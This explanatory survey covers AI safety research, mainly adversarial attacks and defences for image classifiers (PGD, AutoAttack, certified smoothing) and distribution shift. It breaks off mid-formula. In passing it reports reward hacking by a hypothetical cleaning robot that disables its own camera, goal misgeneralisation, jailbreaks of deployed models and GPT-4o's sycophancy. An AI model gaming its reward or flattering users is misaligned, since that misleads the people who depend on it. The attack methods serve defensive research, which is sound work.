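# Ten years of research on AI robustness, interpretability and reward learning: what each field has achieved, and how it compares with work on capability

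## What the three fields study and how their progress can be judged

Robustness, interpretability and reward learning are fields within AI safety, the technical research that aims to find and prevent unintended behaviour in AI systems. Robustness research tries to keep systems working under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside them, and reward learning tries to teach them goals that nobody can write down. All three fields expanded quickly in the second half of the 2010s, but they remain small beside capability work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems do more, or work better or more cheaply. Safety and capability work overlap, so when a newer system behaves better than an older one, it is often hard to say how much of the improvement came from safety research.

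### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its argument with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A simpler version of that robot is enough to show how parameters are adjusted.

Suppose the robot has to decide whether a floor tile is dirty. For a tile with a coffee stain, its camera gives a darkness reading of 1 and a wetness reading of 0.5. A very simple network multiplies each reading by a parameter and adds the results. With parameters of 0.2 and 0.4, the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, on a scale where 1 means dirty and 0 means clean. A person has labelled this tile dirty, so the network is off by 0.6. A loss function turns such errors into a single number that is large when the network does badly. Squaring the error is a common choice,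 and here it gives a loss of 0.36.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually tweaking the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient shows which way to tweak them. It has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. For the stained tile the entries are −1.2 and −0.6. Raising either parameter would therefore lower the loss, and the darkness parameter has twice the effect because its reading was twice as large. A training step subtracts a small fraction of each entry from its parameter. Subtracting a tenth makes the parameters 0.32 and 0.46, the output 0.55 and the loss about 0.20. The computer then repeats this over many thousands of labelled tiles.

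Practical networks arrange such sums in layers, each feeding the next, with a simple non-linear step between layers, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Without that step, the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The largest networks have many billions of parameters, but the procedure is much the same.

So far the robot can only label tiles. To clean them it needs a policy, a rule that takes what the robot perceives and assigns a probability to each possible action, say 30% to mopping and 70% to driving on. The policy is usually a neural network too. The designer writes a reward function instead of labelling the right action at every moment. This function gives a number to each outcome or action, and might give one point for every tile that the camera stops registering as dirty. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against such a function.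 The robot acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions that received more reward than usual become more probable. If mopping gets a point and driving on gets nothing, the probability of mopping rises above 30%. The algorithm uses gradients here too, but now it changes the parameters in the direction that increases reward.

### Three kinds of failure

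*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) defines robustness research as work on systems that seem to do well in general but fail in certain circumstances. One cause of failure is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a cleaning robot trained in offices may make mistakes on a factory floor. Another cause is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, such as a printed pattern designed to make the robot's detector read a filthy tile as clean. The paper's definition also includes attacks that corrupt the training data, and tools for showing that a system will work reliably under stated assumptions.

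Interpretability addresses a different problem, which is that people cannot understand how a large system makes its decisions. With two parameters, anyone can see that the robot weighs darkness and wetness, and by how much. With billions, as Toner and Acharya point out, the parameters are still easy to inspect, but they are just numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Even if the robot cleans well, its owner cannot tell whether it recognises dirt or only the shadows under desks until someone moves the desks.

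Reward learning addresses the problem of a system being given the wrong goal. The robot above earns points when its camera stops registering dirt, and Amodei and colleagues note that it could earn them without cleaning, by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Scoring highly on the reward while failing to do what the designers wanted is called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), writing for the AI company DeepMind, use the broader term specification gaming and compare it to a student copying homework to get the marks. In reward learning, the system works out what its objective should be, typically from human demonstrations or judgements, so the designer need not write the objective down in full.

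More training data might fix the robot's confusion on the factory floor, but it would not fix reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues define a wrong objective as one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Rudner and Toner distinguish three specifications that can differ from one another: the ideal specification (move the mug without breaking anything), the design specification (a formula with penalties for slowness and for coming too close to objects) and the revealed specification (what the robot does once deployed). Reward learning tries to narrow the gap between the ideal and design specifications.

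*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a cleaner formal version of this distinction. It is a set of small test environments, each with a performance function hidden from the agent. A failure is a robustness problem if the hidden function matches the reward the agent sees, and a specification problem if the two differ. For the cleaning robot, the hidden function would count the tiles that are actually clean.

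Some failures still fall into more than one field. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe agents in the video game CoinRun that keep running to the end of a level after the experimenters have moved the coin elsewhere. The agents play as skilfully as before and their reward was never wrong, yet under distribution shift they pursue a goal nobody intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it could count as a problem of either robustness or reward learning.

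### How the three came to be grouped

The grouping is fairly recent and somewhat arbitrary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known early agenda for AI safety, set out five problems for machine-learning researchers and sorted them by where in the design process things go wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. The need for scalable oversight arises when the right objective takes too many resources to check often. Unsafe exploration and distribution shift come from the learning process itself. Interpretability (which the paper called transparency) and security against malicious attackers now look central to AI safety, but each got only one line in a list of related topics near the end.

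In September 2018, a DeepMind post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others proposed a new division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Robustness now covered hostile inputs as well as distribution shift and unsafe exploration. Assurance included interpretability. An overview of the scheme by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes interpretability as the effort to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system.

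Toner and Acharya, both then at the centre, adapted DeepMind's categories and a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy. They wanted to find AI safety research in a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by who cites whom, so they needed categories they could search for. They used keywords for each field to find 42 candidate groups of papers, then read titles and abstracts to narrow these to eight. Robustness was the most cohesive category. They judged 96% of the papers in its largest group relevant, compared with 68% in the largest group for reward learning.

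They concluded that reward learning "may be a more awkward fit" for AI safety than the other two fields. All the groups they found for it were in research on human-robot interaction, and much of the work seemed to aim at making robots more responsive to individual users. They were unsure whether to count learning from demonstrations, since a robot can copy a movement without anyone having learned more about how to express a goal. This doubt also matters outside robotics. A system that better understands what people want is both more useful and safer, so the same reward learning experiment can be both capability and safety work.

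Later writers have divided the subject differently, though *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) still works from a list close to that of 2016. Ji and colleagues name robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as objectives, treat learning from feedback as a research area that serves several of them, and warn that areas and objectives do not match one to one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, is organised by the stages of ordinary safety engineering. Reward hacking falls under specifying what a system should do, resistance to tampering under designing it, and interpretability under verifying that it meets the specification.

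### Three tests of progress

The most common evidence of progress is a better score on a fixed benchmark, a set of test questions or images that everyone uses. Benchmarks are cheap to run and let laboratories check each other's claims, but scores on the ones used in safety research can rise for reasons unrelated to that research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and gave each model a capability score based on the single dimension along which the models differed most. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on benchmarks that researchers use for safety.

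The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions meant to measure how well a model's answers suit human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" measures behaved much like ability tests. The models are old by now, but the method applies to any benchmark. A high correlation undermines the claim that safety research produced an improvement, although users still benefit if more capable models follow instructions better. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark is good.

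A harder test is to survive an attempt at defeating the method. In robustness research this means an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls such an attempt a necessary part of any proposed defence and adds a rule for keeping score. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the model classifies image *x* correctly and 0 if not, and let *a* range over the available attacks. The lenient practice is to average over images for each attack and report the worst average:

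min over *a* of [ mean over *x* of *f*(*a*(*x*)) ]

The stricter practice picks the most damaging attack for each image and then averages:

mean over *x* of [ min over *a* of *f*(*a*(*x*)) ]

If one attack fools a model on only the first five of ten images and another on only the last five, the model's accuracy is 50% by the lenient measure, which scores each attack separately, and zero by the strict measure, which counts an image as correct only if the model withstands both attacks. The strict measure is the right one because a real attacker would choose the attack that works on each image.

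Even strict scoring helps only if the attacks are strong. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes models that are obscure to an attack, meaning that they have weak points the attack cannot find. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published defences, looked in each paper for reasons the defence might still fail, and built an attack around those reasons. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that stronger attacks eventually broke most proposed defences. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a failed attack does not prove it, because a stronger attack might succeed. Casper and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the worst behaviour testers find in a safety evaluation is a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

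The same idea applies to the other two fields. Testers can plant a known flaw in a network and check whether an interpretability method finds it. They can test a learned reward by having an agent optimise hard against it. This second test gets harder to pass as capability grows, because more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, according to research that Ji and colleagues cite.

For the public, the most important measure of progress is whether a method is used in deployed systems and has a measurable effect there. Measuring that effect requires a comparison, for example between people with and without access to a system, or between incident rates before and after a safeguard is introduced. Casper and colleagues compare such field tests to clinical trials, which start small and expand as evidence comes in. They also acknowledge that the effects of AI on society are diffuse and hard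 to determine, and that researchers neglect them. Most safety methods have less evidence of this kind than of any other.

A field can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests weigh a system's behaviour differently. A benchmark averages over inputs chosen in advance, while an adaptive attack looks for the worst input within stated limits. Results in deployment depend on how often each input occurs, how much harm results, and whether anyone adopts the method. In 2019 DeepMind's *robust and verified ai* reported on agents that would have passed a benchmark average because they matched human performance on average at navigating 3D mazes. An adversarial search nevertheless found some surprisingly simple mazes in which they never reached the goal.

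Casper and colleagues judge developers' efforts to stop harmful requests to commercial language models useful, but they also cite a 2025 competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 deployed models. They also report that in April 2025 OpenAI failed to detect in its evaluations before release that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, to the point of affirming some users' self-harm. The problem emerged once the model was in use. Sound methods may also go unused, and they write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing techniques.

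Which test should count most depends on what a system will face. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts a spam detector, which is attacked by real people with limited access to it, with a self-driving car's vision system, whose evaluators may want to know its worst-case performance even if no one is attacking it. A cleaning robot in a locked office faces almost no risk of attack. Its owner could reasonably accept a weakness to printed patterns if someone other than the robot checks that the floors are clean.

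## Image classifiers attacked with small pixel changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change an image classifier's answer almost at will by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in an altered set "ostrich".

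To find these changes, they took an image *x* and a wrong label *l* and searched for the smallest change *r* that would make the network give *x* + *r* the label *l*. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss for the label *l*, and adjusted the weight until the change was only just large enough to work.

The result was surprising because the same networks classified images with random noise fairly well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial examples built for one small network also fooled an even smaller one 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never did. Some even fooled networks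 trained on entirely different images, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run.

### Why small changes add up

Many researchers at first blamed adversarial examples on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks were too linear, and that a plain weighted sum has the same weakness if it has enough inputs.

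Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. An attacker may move each input by at most 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Suppose the classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. To raise the score, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and decreases every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes now push the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

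8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

On average, each input contributes only about 0.0003 to this shift. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each change is equally likely to be up or down, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image it may behave roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. Unlike a trainer, the attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates how the loss changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then moves every input by the full allowance *ε* in the direction that raises the loss:

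*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. With *ε* at 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

The linear explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption and found that networks were considerably less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. In more recent theoretical work, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is typical of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters and were long the standard design for vision.

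### Training on attacked images

One remedy is to train the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network trained to resist one attack can still be vulnerable to others. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained against large one-step changes had no robustness to an attack that took several smaller steps.

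Their own approach was to state what a robust network should achieve before choosing any particular attack. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of { mean over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ] }

*S* is the set of allowed changes, such as those that move no pixel value by more than 8/255. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that raises the loss most for a given image. In the outer part, the trainer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the loss stayed low for every image under every allowed change, no attack within the limit could succeed.

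Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed range around the image.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each input.
3. Move every input by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If an input has left its allowed range, put it back at the nearest edge of the range. This is the projection.
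5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

For colour images they limited the change in each input value to eight brightness levels and used steps of two. A value that starts at 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient points upwards three times in a row. The value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which is out of range, so the projection returns it to 108. The other values have also changed by then, so the gradient may now point downwards, in which case the next step moves this value to 106. The one-step attack uses only one gradient, so it can't make this kind of correction.

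After seven such steps, the training algorithm updates the parameters on the attacked images as it would on ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

The method also depends on PGD being a strong attack. To check this, Mądry and colleagues took a few images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. They had only experimental evidence for this, but the conjecture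 has held up better than most claims in the field.

Their main result was on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly after an attack, was 56.1% against the one-step method and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. They called this significant but "still far from satisfactory". Robustness also required larger networks. Small ones trained against PGD ended up giving the same label to every image.

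### How other defences fell

Meanwhile, other researchers were publishing defences that seemed to do much better. Some of the claims were clearly impossible. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel value by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a change of just over 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

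Most of the errors were harder to spot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on depriving the attacker of a usable gradient. An attack like PGD then gets stuck, although adversarial examples still exist and other methods can find them. The paper describes three ways in which this happens, each with an attack that gets around it:

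- Some defences clean the image with an operation that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the operation as usual, but calculates the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged.
- Some add randomness, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some pass the image through a very long chain of calculations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

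These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences that hid gradients and partly defeated the other. Without the adversarial training that some of the seven added, accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the rest. The two defences that did not hide gradients were the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a closely related method.

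The same paper lists five warning signs of hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, or random guessing finding adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks do not. Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still have hidden gradients.

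According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no paper that proposed a defence included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet the paper still broke all thirteen defences it examined, and most gave no more protection than an undefended or baseline model.

The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. In other cases their attack maximised a quantity that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search could have missed the adversarial examples. One of the thirteen defences, *k*-winners-take-all, keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless to an attacker. The attacker can instead use a search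 method that needs no gradient. Some defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it, because the networks had trained against an attack that rarely found adversarial examples.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

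### A standard test

A reader cannot spend weeks attacking each new defence to test it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

They began by correcting two weaknesses of PGD, one of which was its fixed step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and checks at intervals how many of the recent steps raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, it halves the step size and continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

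The other weakness was the usual loss function, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose the network's raw scores for three labels are 10, 8 and 5. A defender could multiply them all by 1,000 without changing any decision, but the probability of the top label would then round to 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD would have no gradient to follow, so the network would look robust. Croce and Hein found that a published CIFAR-10 model owed much of its apparent robustness to this effect. They used a loss based on a ratio instead. Its numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and its denominator is the highest score minus the third highest. In the example, the ratio is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4, whether or not the scores are multiplied. The label changes when the ratio falls below zero, so the attack tries to lower it.

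AutoAttack consists of two versions of Auto-PGD, each with a different loss, and two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack uses only the network's output, not its gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

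RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, ranks models by their AutoAttack results. Its entry rules are meant to exclude defences that only hinder gradient-based attacks. Researchers still use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack only as a minimum test that any new defence should pass. It is a reasonable way to compare adversarially trained models, but it gives much weaker evidence for a new kind of defence, because that defence might fail in a way that none of the four attacks covers.

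### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

A common test made progress easier to follow. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 71.07% in 2023, when Peng and colleagues improved the design of a widely used network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. All these figures are for changes of at most 8/255 to each input value.

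| Year | Work | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20 steps of PGD |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |

The gain since 2017 is probably slightly larger than the table shows, because AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD alone. Accuracy on unaltered images has recovered too, although the best ordinary classifiers now get almost all of them right.

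Much of the improvement came from more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, and researchers now use image generators to make millions more. Wu and colleagues found that their smaller model's robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.9% when they trained it on the original images alone to 73.8% when nine tenths of the training images were generated.

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, wanted to know how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images at several levels of quality. Then they fitted formulas to the results, the simplest of which has the form

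*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*L* is the loss, which combines performance on attacked and unaltered images. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Better images lower *E* and change how much adding more of them reduces the loss.

The formulas implied that the previous best adversarially trained networks were too large for the amount of computation used, and that their training included too few images. The team therefore trained a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computation as an earlier record-holder of 267 million, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record of 73.71% took a larger network, 500 million training samples (some of them repeats) and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Every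 step of adversarial training includes an attack, and by the team's count, a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The exact number is unreliable because it extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation of their largest run. It also assumes that training methods and network designs don't change. The vision transformer shows that a different design can help, but it beat the 2024 result by only 1.3 percentage points, and no published result suggests that 90% is close.

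### When the attack changes the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people can still recognise all the attacked images, since a ceiling at 90% would be odd if they could. They showed three members of their own team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The human testers classified about 64% of these correctly on average. Assuming they would classify all the other test images correctly, human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

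The attack had changed what many of these images showed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four testers labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence, which left 727 images invalid. Of these, 39% seemed to show a different object clearly enough that most of the human testers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clearly visible object. A limit of 8/255 per input was supposed to keep the correct label unchanged, but it sometimes fails on images this small.

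By the stricter count, 7.3% of the 10,000 test images no longer fit their labels after the attack, although the finding is often summarised as a tenth of attacked images. The testers were only three people from the research team, and they also got some of the unaltered versions wrong, so the attack did not cause every error. Even so, excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for some of the network's failures, but people remain 17 points ahead on the valid ones.

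### Guarantees from random noise

Every figure so far reflects only the attacks that were tried, so a better attack could lower it. Certified defences offer proof of robustness instead. The best-known method that can work with large networks is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the network label them all and returns the most common label.

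Suppose 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat". An attacker who shifts the image by some distance shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. This does the most damage if the region that the network labels "cat" ends at a flat boundary lying straight across the attacker's path. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so in this worst case the image sits 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. The attacker has to cover that whole distance before "cat" loses its majority. With noise of standard deviation *σ* = 0.25, the image is safe up to a distance of 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. The general formula for the safe radius is

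*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

where *p*₁ is the share of noisy copies with the most common label, *p*₂ the share with the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations (0.9 becomes 1.28). If the other 10% all get the same label, this gives 0.32 again.

Within that radius no attack can change the answer, including attacks not yet invented. The shares are estimated from a sample, so there is a small chance of error, which the defender can set in advance. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong to begin with. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues on certified defences. Such an attack can change an image by more than the certified radius and produce one that has a wrong label and its own certificate. This does not refute the mathematics,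 which covers only changes within the radius.

Certifying an image takes much more computation than classifying it. An ordinary classifier runs the network once per image, whereas a good certificate can take 100,000 runs. The certified radius is also small compared with the changes allowed in the tests above. It measures straight-line distance across all inputs together, and moving each of 3,072 inputs by 8/255 covers a distance of 1.74. Even if the network gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the defender could be 99.9% confident only that the true share was above about 0.9999, which gives a radius of 3.8*σ*. To reach 1.74, *σ* would have to be about 0.46, almost half the range from black to white, and few small photographs would be recognisable under that much noise. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training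 when the allowed changes were large.

The situation is still roughly the same. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which covers AI systems that take both images and text, finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. It reports that adversarial training survives adaptive attacks but has serious limits: it scales poorly to larger models, loses some accuracy on unaltered images and does not generalise to other kinds of attack.

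### Does the pixel problem matter?

A common objection is that hardly any real attacker would work this way. Someone who wants to fool a camera can put a sticker on the object, rotate it or use a different photograph, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of an original. Most attackers also cannot see the network's parameters, which makes an attack much harder. When Mądry and colleagues built attacks on an undefended copy of their network and tried them on the defended one, its accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others, so success on this problem might be of little practical use.

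Bartoldson and colleagues accept part of this criticism and want attack rules that guarantee valid images. They still find the lack of a strong defence on CIFAR-10 concerning, because it suggests that making much larger general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible. The worry is reasonable, though results on CIFAR-10 cannot settle it. The defender in these tests has advantages that few real defenders have: there are only ten labels, the limit on the attacker is known in advance, and the network can train on almost exactly the attack it will face. Even so, the 2024 network fails on about a fifth of the valid images. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work against an attacker who chooses the limit. Even a method that succeeded would still need testing against stickers and rotations.

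## Image classifiers on data unlike their training data

Image classifiers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Their accuracy can fall when images come from a new camera, a different hospital or just a fresh batch of photographs, because the new images differ from those they trained on. The difference can be so slight that the people who collected the images cannot say what it is. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found such a case in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, although they had tried to avoid any difference.

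### A second ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 1.2 million images for training, was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers. By 2019 researchers had been testing models on the same images for almost a decade, so their models might have become tuned to those images. To find out, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images, called ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the website that had supplied many of the originals. They then paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, with instructions close to the original ones.

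Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old ones. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With so many images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Excessive tuning to the old images was also an unlikely cause, because it should have hurt the newest models most. But the ranking of models hardly changed, and the more accurate ones lost slightly less.

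Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, probably because of how the workers chose them. At least ten workers judged each image. For the main test set, the team tried to match how often workers had picked the original images. They also built two easier sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original level on the main set, 3.2 points below on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above on a set of the ten most frequently picked images in each class. Although the team had checked the labels in all three sets, the choice of images affected accuracy about as much as the choice among all the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

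People seem to handle new images better than models do. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, for which the team also collected new images, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even though the test used the images that models found hardest.

### Fog and new hospitals

Accuracy falls on ImageNetV2, but the results do not show which property of the images is responsible. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) instead altered the ordinary ImageNet test images in known ways for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. One is fog, which a program draws differently over each image. Unlike adversarial changes, these corruptions do not depend on the model being tested.

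Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption. For every 100 errors that AlexNet made, ResNet-50, a newer and much more accurate network, made 55 on clean images, 66 in fog, and about 77 on average across all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 was better on every corruption, but its lead was smaller than on clean images.

Real shifts seldom consist of a single type of image corruption. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the shift comes from a practical application. In one, a model trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals is tested on slides from a hospital that was not in its training data. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out images from the familiar hospitals and 70.3% on images from the new one. Some of this gap may arise because the new hospital's slides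 are inherently harder to classify, a problem that Koh and colleagues discuss for comparisons of this kind. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied a good deal between training runs.

WILDS includes only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance, so it is not a representative sample of real-world shifts. It excludes, for example, a test of object recognition for self-driving cars in different places, where performance did not drop. The benchmark therefore shows that ordinary changes of setting can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do.

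### Effective robustness

Higher accuracy on shifted images does not necessarily mean that a model resists shift better. It may simply be a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two, called effective robustness. It is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

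*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

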